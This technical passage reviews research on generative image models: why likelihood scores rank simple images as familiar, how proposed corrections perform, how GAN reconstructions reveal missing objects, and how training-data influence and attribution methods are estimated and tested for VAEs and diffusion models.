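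After training on CIFAR-10, which contains dogs, trucks, ships and other objects, Glow gave new CIFAR-10 images an average of 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, 2.389. Fewer bits mean a higher density, so the model favoured images from a set it had never trained on, by about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST gave clothes 2.958 and handwritten digits 1.833. The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher density. Averaging five separately trained models did not remove the effect. Images of a single constant colour received the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

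Nalisnick and colleagues explain part of this with a calculation. They approximate log p by a quadratic function around the average image, which is nearly the same for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The difference in average log-density then depends on the curvature of log p and on how much the pixel values vary in each set. For a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, the difference becomes

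$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right]$$

where σ_ψ² is the variance of the code distribution and the α's depend on the network's parameters, one for each colour channel. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which the variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN. Squares cannot be negative, so the house numbers come out ahead whatever the parameters are. The approximation is crude and covers only this restricted model, but it correctly predicted that reducing an image's contrast would raise its density.

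PXGen keeps the two parts of a VAE's loss separate, so these results do not directly refute its scores. In the ordinary Glow model, the code term alone ranked house numbers slightly below CIFAR-10 images, as it should, but adding the volume term reversed the order. Separate scores can therefore keep information that is lost when they are added. But distances between codes are not reliable either. Xiao and colleagues tested one such distance on their CIFAR-10 VAE, and it separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images worse than chance.

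### Correcting for complexity and other repairs

Researchers usually judge a score for detecting unfamiliar images by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means the order is almost completely reversed.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the failure to image complexity. In one experiment, they averaged random noise over increasingly large blocks until each image had a single colour, and gave the results to a model trained on CIFAR-10. The model assigned higher probability each time the block size increased, although none of the images resembled the training data. They then measured each image's complexity by its size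 after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between complexity and log-probability was below −0.9.

Their corrected score subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's figure:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

For example, if a photograph of a dog has 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and compresses to 5.5, S is −2. A house number with 2.4 under the model and 3.4 after compression has an S of −1, so it now counts as the less familiar of the two. The compressor serves as a general model of images, and S asks how much better the trained model does than that. With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. (The typicality score for diffusion models, which compares an image's denoising error with and without its label, also measures an image against a baseline.)

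The correction works less well for VAEs. Xiao and colleagues found that it had an AUROC of only 0.032 for telling random noise from CIFAR-10 images, although the uncorrected probability separated the two perfectly. A VAE's probabilities differ less between sets of images than Glow's do, so the very large compressed size of noise outweighs the difference in probability.

Their alternative, likelihood regret, measures how much the bound for one image improves when one tunes the encoder to that image alone:

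1. Compute the bound on the image's log-probability with the trained VAE.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder, or just the mean and standard deviation it returned, to raise the bound for this image.
3. Subtract the first value from the new one.

The encoder should already be nearly optimal for images like those it trained on, so their regret should be small. For house numbers and the CIFAR-10 VAE, regret had an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.193 for probability. This works only if the decoder stays fixed. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted the decoder too, the AUROC fell to 0.195, because a VAE that can change completely will fit almost any single image. Regret therefore measures how familiar an image is to the encoder. Computing it requires access to gradients, which PXGen does not need.

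Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, address why the model never generates house numbers even though they have such high density. Their answer is that a region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume, so a high-density region can still have a very low probability if its volume is tiny.

In their three-dimensional example, a model puts 99.9% of its probability on a thin sheet, with a spread of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. The remaining 0.1% lies on a needle, with a spread of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. The needle's volume is 10,000 times smaller than the sheet's, so its density is about ten times higher, yet the model draws only one sample in a thousand from it. Simple images correspond to the needle because they vary in fewer ways.

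Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate the local intrinsic dimension of each image, which is the number of directions in which one can move away from it without leaving the high-density region. They count an image as familiar only if both its density and this dimension are high. They compared the method with earlier repairs on the same flows, including likelihood ratios, which use a second model trained on distorted images as the baseline. The AUROCs were:

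| Score | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | Trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability density | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| Complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.302 |
| Density and local dimension | 0.936 | 0.987 |

The right-hand column shows that the older corrections worsen a score that already worked. Kamkari and colleagues' method avoids this, but its AUROC was only 0.655 for CIFAR-10 models tested on photographs of faces. They implemented it for flows and diffusion models, and expect it to work for VAEs too. They also found that some flows assign lower density to images they generated than to unfamiliar images. PXGen takes its thresholds from generated images, so if density were the score, many unfamiliar anchors would pass with such a model.

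Reconstruction error did much better in tests of diffusion models than the VAE results suggest, with an AUROC of 0.876 for house numbers. That method compared images using another trained network's features instead of pixel by pixel, which again shows how much a score's performance depends on its formula.

### Simple images score well even after training on one complex image

Two papers from 2026 find that simple inputs also score higher in newer models and on other kinds of data. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms this for rectified flows, a relative of diffusion models, and warns that the effect also biases tests of whether an image was in the training set. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports the same effect for recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The more the researchers smoothed a recording,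 the higher the probability the model gave it, and completely flat channels also scored highly.

Lu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against treating a good score as a sign of familiarity. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of model, and smooth, plain images consistently came first. They then retrained two models on a single image, the one with the lowest density in the training set. The new rankings still had correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with the original ones, where 1 means an identical order. Training on one complex image would not make thousands of plain ones familiar, so most of the ranking must have another source. Lu and colleagues don't claim to know the source, and one model, DINOv2, did not fit the pattern on CIFAR-10.

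They also argue that Serrà and colleagues' correction doesn't remove the preference for simple images, because the corrected Glow ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with compressibility. That figure needs checking, because their complexity measure gives simple images high values. Adding such a measure to the log-probability would strengthen the preference instead of cancelling it, and their label, "Glow+JPEG complexity", doesn't show whether they did this.

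*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes the repairs for reducing everything a model computes to one or a few numbers. It proposes keeping the probabilities from every part of the model. However, its method judges batches of examples, while PXGen has to score each anchor separately.

### From a familiar image to a concept

Even a score that detected unfamiliar images perfectly would not show which concept a model had learned. Nearly every zero in MNIST is a closed loop, a curved stroke, a centred object and a white shape on black, and a model that had learned any of these could give a new zero a good score. To find out which it had learned, one would have to change one property at a time, for instance by cutting a gap in the loop or swapping black and white, and see which change worsens the score.

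The scores seem to respond to texture more than to content. Likelihood regret performed worst when Xiao and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 VAE on faces (0.714) and on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs (0.691). They attribute this to the images' textures, which resemble those in CIFAR-10. Faces are not among the objects in CIFAR-10, so a score that reflected the model's object concepts should have easily separated faces from CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues likewise suspect that their models captured low-level statistics rather than meaning.

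### What reconstructions reveal about a GAN

Comparing originals with reconstructions can still be informative. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used this comparison to find kinds of object that generative adversarial networks (GANs) leave out, a failure known as mode collapse or mode dropping.

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* first compares the average area that each object class covers in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training images. A segmentation network labels every pixel with one of 336 classes. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms produced too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps. These averages show which objects are scarce, but not what the generator does where one should appear.

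For that, they looked for the generated image closest to a given photograph. A direct search for the latent code failed on their 15-layer generator. The reconstructions were poor even for images that the generator itself had made, so a missing person in one of them might have been the fault of the search. Bau and colleagues therefore split the generator G into a few early layers g₁ to gₙ and the remaining layers G_f:

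$$G(z) = G_f\left(g_n(\cdots g_1(z))\right)$$

They trained a network to guess the code from the image, then searched for small changes to the output of the early layers that would make G_f reproduce the photograph as closely as possible. This is easier than finding a code, and it is enough for their purpose because G_f can produce every image that G can, so if G_f cannot produce something, neither can G.

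The reconstructions were more than 99% accurate on generated images, where the right answer was known, so the search was unlikely to be at fault when something was missing from a reconstructed photograph. The church generator left out large human figures and filled the space as if nobody had been there, rather than drawing distorted people. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

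The 2025 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* presents omitting whole classes as a general tendency of GANs, but Bau and colleagues examined only three designs, trained on churches and several kinds of room. Their evidence on these designs is stronger than a low squared error in PXGen because they draw conclusions only from failed reconstructions. They note that a good reconstruction would not show that the whole generator, G, can produce the image, since G_f, which is only part of it, can produce images that G cannot.

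A similar test would make PXGen's high errors more informative. When a VAE trained on zeros turns a six into a zero, either the encoder has produced a bad code or the decoder can't generate a six. One could keep the decoder fixed and search for the code that best reproduces the six, after checking that the search works on generated images. If the error fell sharply, the encoder had produced a bad code, but if it stayed high, the decoder probably couldn't generate a six from any code.

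## Representative examples and influential examples

An explanation can also describe how the training images affected the model. A representative example belongs to a subset of the training data, and a model retrained on that subset produces output close to the original model's. An influential example is one whose removal changes the model. A set of four numbers is enough to show that the two differ, but Huang and colleagues treat them as the same. They look for the training samples that influence the model most and call them "the most representative training samples".

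### Leaving out one example

Kong and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders*, define the influence of a training example xᵢ on any example z as the loss on z after training without xᵢ, minus the loss on z after training with it:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x_i, z) = \ell(z;\, X \setminus x_i) - \ell(z;\, X)$$

Here X is the training set. If the influence is positive, xᵢ reduced the model's loss on z and is called a proponent of z. If it is negative, xᵢ increased the loss and is called an opponent. Self-influence, IF(xᵢ, xᵢ), is the influence of xᵢ on itself.

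Kong and Chaudhuri first work this out for models so simple that nobody needs to retrain them. One is the kernel density estimator, which puts a Gaussian bump K of fixed width on each of the N training points and averages the bumps. With −log p as the loss, the influence is

$$\mathrm{IF}(x_i, z) = \log\frac{N-1}{N} + \log\frac{\sum_{j} K(z - x_j)}{\sum_{j \neq i} K(z - x_j)}$$

The first term is a small constant penalty, because removing xᵢ gives each remaining bump a little more weight. The second term is large when much of the density at z comes from xᵢ.

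Suppose the training points are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5, and the bumps have width 1. At 0.1, the bumps have heights of 0.397, 0.399, 0.397 and 0.000002. Removing the point 0.1 lowers their sum from 1.193 to 0.794, so the point's self-influence is −0.288 + 0.407 = 0.12. At 5, the point's own bump has a height of 0.399 and the other three add up to 0.000008, so its self-influence is −0.288 + 10.83, or about 10.5.

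The same formula gives the point 0 an influence of 0.117 on the point 0.1, and the point 5 an influence of −0.288. The nearest points are therefore the strongest proponents. (One sentence in the paper has influence growing with distance, but the formula and the summary table both show the opposite.)

Suppose we can keep only one of the four points. A model built on 0.1 alone overlaps with about 75% of the original density, because three quarters of that density lies around the cluster. This makes 0.1 the best single representative, even though it has almost no self-influence. The worst choice is the most self-influential point, 5, because a model built on it alone overlaps with only about a quarter of the density.

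If we keep three points, the answer changes. The three clustered points still reach only 75%, while any two of them together with 5 reach 92%. Whether a point is representative depends on how many others we keep and which ones, so ranking points individually cannot fully capture it.

Kong and Chaudhuri also consider a simple model that behaves differently because it fits one Gaussian to each of several well-separated clusters. Removing a point shifts the mean and spread of its cluster's Gaussian, so a distant member of z's cluster can be a strong opponent of z.

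### VAE-TracIn

Measuring influence exactly on MNIST would take 60,000 training runs, one without each training image. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, estimates influence from gradients instead. A training step on example x moves the parameters slightly against the gradient of the loss on x. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on another example z in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, ∇ℓ(x)·∇ℓ(z). If the gradients are (2, −1) and (1, 1), the dot product is 1, so training on x lowers the loss on z. If the gradient for z is (−1, 1) instead, the dot product is −3, and training on x raises the loss on z.

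TracIn adds up these products over C checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(x, z) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \nabla \ell(x; \theta_c) \cdot \nabla \ell(z; \theta_c)$$

VAE-TracIn, Kong and Chaudhuri's version for VAEs, uses the gradients of both the encoder and the decoder. Because a VAE's loss depends on a randomly drawn code, they average each gradient over 16 draws. They used 30 checkpoints to compute one image's influence on another, but only the last checkpoint to compute self-influence.

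Kong and Chaudhuri first tested whether each training image is its own strongest proponent, checking 128 images per model. With 64 latent dimensions, the share that passed was 0.992 on MNIST (127 images) and 0.609 on CIFAR-10 (78 images). Even 0.609 is far above chance, since the strongest proponent could be any of about 50,000 images. For VAEs trained on a single CIFAR-10 class, the average was 0.998. Kong and Chaudhuri suspect that the model trained on all of CIFAR-10 underfits its data.

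The test shows that images can be told apart by their gradients, but not that removing an image would have the predicted effect. Kong and Chaudhuri came closer to testing this with the ten single-class models. They correlated the scores with actual changes in loss between consecutive checkpoints and found correlations from 0.613 to 0.934. But these checkpoints came from the first 1,000 of 1.5 million training steps, and the comparison covers the effect of a training step, not of leaving an image out from the start.

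Self-influence rose with the loss in every VAE trained in the study. Images with high self-influence were hard to recognize or had strong contrast, and those with low self-influence shared simple shapes or backgrounds. The way TracIn is calculated partly explains the link with loss. At a single checkpoint, an image's self-influence is the squared length of its own loss gradient. For a squared error r², the gradient is proportional to r, so its squared length grows with r² unless the other factors in the gradient cancel that growth.

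For MNIST, Kong and Chaudhuri took the 0.1% of training images with the highest influence on each of 128 test digits (the strongest proponents) and the 0.1% with the lowest (the strongest opponents). About 80% of the strongest proponents showed the same digit as the test image, and so did about 40% of the strongest opponents. With ten digits, about 10% would match by chance. The opponents of a 2 were often other 2s with a different thickness or style, similar to what happens when fitting a Gaussian to each cluster. An opponent is therefore not necessarily mislabelled or misplaced.

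On CIFAR-10, the strongest proponents had longer latent codes, with an average length of 7.42 against 5.06 for all training images. These proponents tended to be bright or high-contrast pictures in the colours of the test image. Such images probably have large gradients, which would raise their scores for many test images.

Kong and Chaudhuri also used self-influence to find images that did not belong. They added 1,000 handwritten letters to MNIST and 1,000 photographs of faces to CIFAR-10, trained on the mixtures and ranked all the images by self-influence. The area under the detection curve, which is interpreted like an AUROC, was 0.887 for the letters and 0.760 for the faces with 128 latent dimensions.

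A VAE seems to model ordinary digits just as well without its most self-influential images. Kong and Chaudhuri removed the eight images with the highest self-influence from the mixture of digits and letters and retrained the model, and the average loss on test digits fell by 1.4%. Removing 1,024 images gave the same loss as removing eight. They report no comparison with random removal, so the small improvement may be variation between training runs.

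### PXGen's removal experiment

Huang and colleagues tested PXGen against VAE-TracIn on a VAE trained on 5,923 handwritten zeros. This time the anchors were the training images themselves. PXGen sorted them into its four groups and ranked them by the sum of their divergence and squared error, with low values counting as more representative. Huang and colleagues then retrained the model on smaller and smaller parts of the data under four conditions:

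- M-HIHE kept the zeros with high affinity on both scores and dropped the rest.
- M-Others dropped zeros from the high-affinity group instead, starting with those that PXGen ranked as most representative.
- M-Random dropped the same number of zeros at random.
- M-TracIn dropped the zeros with the lowest influence according to VAE-TracIn, averaged over 3,500 images generated by the original model.

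Huang and colleagues scored each retrained model by the FID between its images and those of the original model. They show the results only as curves. They report that M-HIHE stayed closer to the original than M-TracIn, and conclude that PXGen finds more representative training data. They also report similar trends when comparing the first three conditions on a model trained on fives, and say that PXGen ran at least a hundred times faster than VAE-TracIn.

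PXGen's ranking value is close to the model's own loss. Both add a divergence to a reconstruction error, and only the weights may differ. If the error is a mean over 784 pixels, it counts for much less than in a loss that sums it over all pixels. For the invented anchor with a divergence of 1.64 and a mean error of 0.03, the divergence makes up 98% of the ranking value. But an image gets into the high-affinity group only if both parts are low, so its loss is fairly low under any reasonable weighting.

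According to VAE-TracIn, images with a low loss have low self-influence. Removing any one of the zeros that PXGen calls most representative should therefore usually matter little, as with the point 0.1 among the four numbers. The experiment does not support Huang and colleagues' claim to have found the samples that influence the model most, because keeping a model's typical examples can leave it unchanged even if none of them matters much individually.

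M-TracIn ranked training images by their average influence on generated images, which is a fairer comparison than self-influence but still has a weakness. In the TracIn formula, this average is the dot product of a training image's gradient and the average gradient of the generated images. When training has converged, the average gradient over the training images is close to zero. If the generated images resemble the training images, their average gradient is also small, and at late checkpoints the ranking depends largely on how the generated images differ from real ones. A bright or unusual image of a zero could then rank near the top because its gradient is large.

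The measure of success also favors PXGen, because the high-affinity group consists of zeros that the model handles about as well as its own output, and a model retrained on these should generate similar images. The comparison supports the claim that typical, low-loss zeros preserve the model's average output better than zeros with high average TracIn scores. Huang and colleagues don't report the FID between the original model and another trained on all 5,923 zeros from a new random start, which is also needed to judge the size of the difference.

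### Estimating influence in diffusion models

Most recent work on influence concerns diffusion models, whose denoising loss can be used in place of a VAE's loss. These methods are called training-data attribution methods. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) applied one of them, TRAK, to diffusion models. Park and colleagues had introduced TRAK earlier that year, mainly for classifiers.

TRAK treats the network as if its output changed linearly with its parameters. It computes a gradient g for each example, compresses it by random projection, and corrects the product of two gradients with a matrix G, the average of ggᵀ over the training data. Leaving out a factor for how badly the model fits each training example, the score is

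$$\tau(x_i, z) = g(z)^{\top} G^{-1} g(x_i)$$

The matrix discounts directions in which many training examples already push the model. For example, suppose G has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the generated image has gradient (1, 1). A training image with gradient (10, 0) has a plain product of 10, while one with gradient (0, 2) has a product of 2. After the correction, their scores are 0.1 and 2. The first image's score falls because many other training images would push the model in the same direction even if that image were removed.

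*Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) developed this into D-TRAK. According to *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), D-TRAK began with the gradient of the ordinary denoising loss, but other functions gave better attributions. The best-known version uses the squared size of the network's output, a choice with no obvious justification in the theory of influence.

A change in loss is a poor measure of a change in output. Suppose the true noise in one pixel is 0, the original model predicts 1, and a retrained model predicts −1. Both predictions have a squared error of 1, so the loss is unchanged even though the prediction has moved by 2. The Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) therefore estimates how much the noise predictions, rather than the loss, would change if the model were retrained without a given training image.

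Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, start from the classical theory. They ask how the best parameters would shift if the loss gave one training example slightly less weight, then extend the answer to removing it completely. For a quantity m measured on z, the estimated change is

$$\Delta m(z) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla m(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x_i)$$

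where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes how steeply the loss curves in every direction. TracIn does without this matrix and adds up plain products over several checkpoints.

The Hessian is too large to store. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 590,000 weights, so its block of the Hessian has about 3.5 × 10¹¹ entries. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the K-FAC approximation, which replaces this block with the Kronecker product of two 768 × 768 matrices that together have about 1.2 million entries. They show that earlier methods, including D-TRAK, are special cases of the same framework, and report better results than these methods on the usual tests without tuning for each case.

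### Testing attribution by retraining

The most common of these tests is the linear datamodeling score. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the procedure, with the denoising loss on a generated image as the output to predict:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data and train a new model on each.
2. Measure the output of every new model for the chosen image.
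3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the sums and the measured outputs.

Suppose four training examples, a, b, c and d, have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1. The sums for the subsets {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {c, d} are 4, 3, 0 and −1. If ordering the subsets by their measured outputs gives the same order with only the middle two swapped, the rank correlation is 0.8.

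The test assumes that effects add up, which fails when examples can replace each other. Among the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5, the three clustered points each have an influence of about 0.12 on the point 0.1, or 0.35 together. But removing all three raises the loss at 0.1 by 11.7, over thirty times as much. A method could therefore estimate each example's influence correctly and still fail to predict the effect of removing a group.

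In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) advise against the linear datamodeling score and use a more direct test. They generate 20 images, remove the 2% of training images that a method ranks highest for each, and retrain from scratch. They then regenerate the images from the same starting noise. For CIFAR-10, this removes 1,000 training images per generated image, and up to 40% of the data set in total.

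In a control experiment, removing the same number of training images at random leaves the generated images very similar to the originals. This is also a problem for the linear datamodeling score, which relies on differences between models trained on random subsets of the data. If these differences are small, chance variation between training runs can hide them.

Their own method, MUCS, fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget the generated image while continuing to train on the real data. It then measures which training images the copy denoises worse than the original does. MUCS uses the same noise for both models. With different noise, performance on MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, fell by 19%.

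In September 2026, Liu, Serrà and colleagues repeated the test with two new methods in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*. TID estimates how much the model's denoising of a generated image would change without a given training image. TIDE is a small network that learns to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's internal activity. The figures below are AUCs, averaged over four measures of image similarity. An AUC of 0.5 means that removing the attributed images changes the output no more than removing random images does, and an AUC of 1 means that it always changes the output more.

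| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity (CLIP) | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

The method in the first row picks training images that look like the generated one according to CLIP, a separate network, and ignores the diffusion model. On MS-COCO it does about as well as D-TRAK. The newer methods are clearly better on the other two data sets, though the two papers share authors and each tests its own methods. Neither paper includes Mlodozeniec and colleagues' full method in its comparison.

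TIDE's main advantage is speed. Serrà and colleagues report in the MUCS paper that, on CIFAR-10, DAS took 67 minutes per generated image and MUCS took 23. TIDE takes milliseconds once it has processed the training set, which is less time than the diffusion model needs to generate the image.

Liu and colleagues also changed one part of TID at a time on CIFAR-10. Using the denoising loss instead of the model's output lowered the AUC by 9.3%, which supports the argument behind DAS. Giving more weight to images with larger gradients lowered it by 6.2%. Liu and colleagues regard gradient size as a nuisance because it depends partly on how difficult an image is and how much noise it contains. The same problem may explain why VAE-TracIn repeatedly selected bright images on CIFAR-10.

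A more exact derivation doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that one approximation of the Hessian is better motivated than the one used in earlier work, but when Liu and colleagues put a version of it into TID, the AUC fell by 5.1%. Adding back correction terms that the derivation calls for changed the AUC by less than 1%. These results come from one data set and one design, so they don't settle which approximation is best in general.

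The retraining test removes the images attributed to all 20 outputs at once, so one output may change partly because of images attributed to the others. Serrà and colleagues found little overlap between the lists of images for different outputs, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also found that the lists from two different methods for the same output almost never overlapped by more than 35%. Several methods can therefore pass the test while attributing the same output to mostly different images.

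If the random control removes 40% of the data and the output barely changes, then the remaining 60% is a representative subset by the definition above, and random choice found it without an explanation method. A method for choosing representative examples therefore has to be judged on much smaller subsets, where random choice starts to fail.

### Different training images, the same model

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of face photographs and split the rest into two sets with no image in common. They trained one denoising network on each set, then generated images from both networks using the same starting noise. They repeated this with sets ranging from 1 to 100,000 images.

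With up to 100 images, each network memorized its training set and generated near copies of those images, so the two networks produced different faces. With 1,000 images, the generated faces were distorted but still resembled particular training images. With 100,000 images, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that didn't resemble any image in either training set, and their error was the same on new photographs as on training photographs at every noise level.

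This is a serious difficulty for attribution. Suppose a method lists the photographs in the first set that are most responsible for a generated face. The second network generates almost the same face without having trained on any of them, so none of them was necessary. A method applied to the second network would have to list completely different photographs.

The retraining tests are compatible with this result, even though removing the right 1,000 images does change the output. The second set of faces replaced every photograph with others of the same kinds, while attribution methods remove similar images together without replacing them, which leaves a gap in the range of images that the model learns from. In the example with four numbers, replacing the points 0, 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 would give almost the same density, but removing them without replacement would destroy that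 part of the model.

For large and varied data sets, it therefore makes more sense to attribute an output to a kind of training image than to single photographs. Two ways to do this are to group examples by their gradients and to find which examples the model learned a particular concept from. A single example can still matter when no other can replace it, as with the memorized faces in the small training sets and the isolated point at 5.

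Some of the explanation may also lie outside the data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement between their networks to inductive biases, the tendencies toward certain solutions that come from a network's design and training procedure. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes the two as complementary, with the design determining which functions a network can represent and the training procedure selecting one of them. If both networks were strongly biased toward the same way of denoising a face, even an accurate ranking of training images would leave out part of the reason for the result.

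## Grouping training data by what the model learns from it

Attributing an output to a kind of training example requires knowing which kinds there are. PXGen sorts anchors into four groups by how well the model handles them, so two unrelated images can end up in the same group, and the groups don't identify these kinds. Other methods use the trained model to determine which examples are alike. One compares a diffusion model's denoising error with and without a label. Several others compare how examples change the model's parameters (weights) during training.

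### Typical patches in a diffusion model

Siglidis, Holynski and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Data Mining Tools*, looked for the details that reveal when or where someone took a photograph. They started with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training on a smaller collection of labelled photographs. They turned each label into a sentence, such as "A portrait from the 1920s." They then measured how much better the model denoises a photograph x with this sentence, c, than with a neutral one, ∅, such as "A portrait." The difference is the typicality score:

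$$T(x|c) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[L_t(x,\epsilon,\varnothing) - L_t(x,\epsilon,c)\right]$$

Here L_t is the squared error of the predicted noise at step t. If the average error on a patch showing a military cap is 0.30 with the neutral sentence and 0.24 with "1940s", the patch's typicality is 0.06. A patch of plain wall with an error of 0.10 in both cases has a typicality of zero, although the model denoises it much better. The subtraction therefore removes much of the advantage that plain images have in scores that use a single error.

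A typical patch is distinctive but not necessarily common. If the denoising error were exactly the negative log-probability, the score would equal log p(x|c) − log p(x), the log of how many times more probable the patch is with the label than without it. A detail found in 2% of portraits from the 1920s and 0.1% of all portraits would score log 20, or about 3. A nose, which nearly every portrait has, would score about zero.

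Siglidis and colleagues turn the scores into groups as follows:

1. Compute the score for every part of an image, using noise levels between 10% and 70% of the full range. The extremes gave high scores to uninformative patches.
2. Average the score over each patch and keep the five highest-scoring patches in each image that don't overlap.
3. Keep the 1,000 highest-scoring patches overall.
4. Describe each patch by the fine-tuned model's internal activity and sort the patches into 32 clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, then moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats.

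Clusters contain about 31 patches on average. The method avoids comparing every patch with every other, which for a million patches would require about 500 billion comparisons.

The clusters for 10,130 photographs of cars included running boards in the 1920s and large grilles on the side of the engine in the 1930s. For the 1980s, they separated the rounded Citroën 2CV from square American cars. In 24,874 portraits, the method found aviator goggles in the 1920s, military caps in the 1940s and baseball caps in the 1950s, and the shape of glasses was informative in many decades. In street views from ten countries, it found American post boxes, Brazilian guard rails, Japanese electricity warning signs and Thai bollards. Siglidis and colleagues judged these clusters by eye. When they ran an older method that doesn't use a generative model on the same street views, it found mostly textures and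 vegetation.

Siglidis and colleagues also tested typicality numerically on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned the model on 108,948 X-rays labelled only with disease names, then checked whether typicality was highest inside the boxes that experts had drawn around abnormal areas in 879 test images. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the top-scoring pixels lie inside the boxes. Fine-tuning raised it from 3.2% to 9.6% overall. The increase was from 2% to 16.6% for masses, but only from 3% to 6% for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The model had therefore learned something about where the diseases appear without location labels, but 9.6% is far too low for finding them reliably. A random ranking of pixels would score about the share of the image that the box covers, which could be several per cent.

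The method fails in two main ways. Some clusters mix different kinds of object, while several others may show the same kind. The score also picks out artefacts, such as marks from printing or scanning old photographs and traces left by processing street views. These artefacts are errors only for someone studying fashion or architecture, because they do help to identify the label. Websites for players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a street view comes from, recommend the processing traces as clues. A cluster of artefacts helps explain the model because it reveals a shortcut.

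Fine-tuning was essential, so the clusters explain the fine-tuned model rather than the original one that people download. Before fine-tuning, the typicality maps for X-rays were mostly noise. When Siglidis and colleagues used the original Stable Diffusion to redraw a French road as a Thai one, it turned the road into a river and removed the utility poles. The fine-tuned model stayed closer to the photograph. Because Siglidis and colleagues chose the data for the last stage of its training, the clusters mainly summarize that data, as the researchers intended. Explaining the original model would require computing the scores without fine-tuning and treating its association of Thailand with rivers as a finding about the model.

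### Quanta: grouping tokens by their gradients

Typicality needs labels, but grouping examples by their gradients does not. TracIn uses the product of two examples' gradients to estimate the influence of one on the other. The same comparison can sort a whole collection by grouping examples that would push the parameters in the same direction during training.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use this to look for what they call quanta. They conjecture that a language model learns separate pieces of knowledge and skill, that it either has a quantum or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, in which the k-th quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). After the model has learned the first n quanta, its remaining avoidable loss comes from all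 the others:

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Many sudden gains in skill can thus add up to the smooth improvement researchers observe as models grow. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of 0.083 for the Pythia language models, so doubling the number of quanta would reduce the avoidable loss by about 6%.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looks for quanta by computing one gradient for each of 10,000 tokens, using a Pythia model with 19 million parameters. It scales every gradient to length 1 and calculates the angle between each pair. The similarity of two tokens is 1 − angle/180°, which gives 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. For example, the gradients (2, −1) and (1, 1) are 72° apart and have a similarity of 0.60, while (2, −1) and (−1, 1) are 162° apart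 and have a similarity of 0.10. Spectral clustering, which finds densely connected parts of a network of similarities, then divides the tokens into 400 groups.

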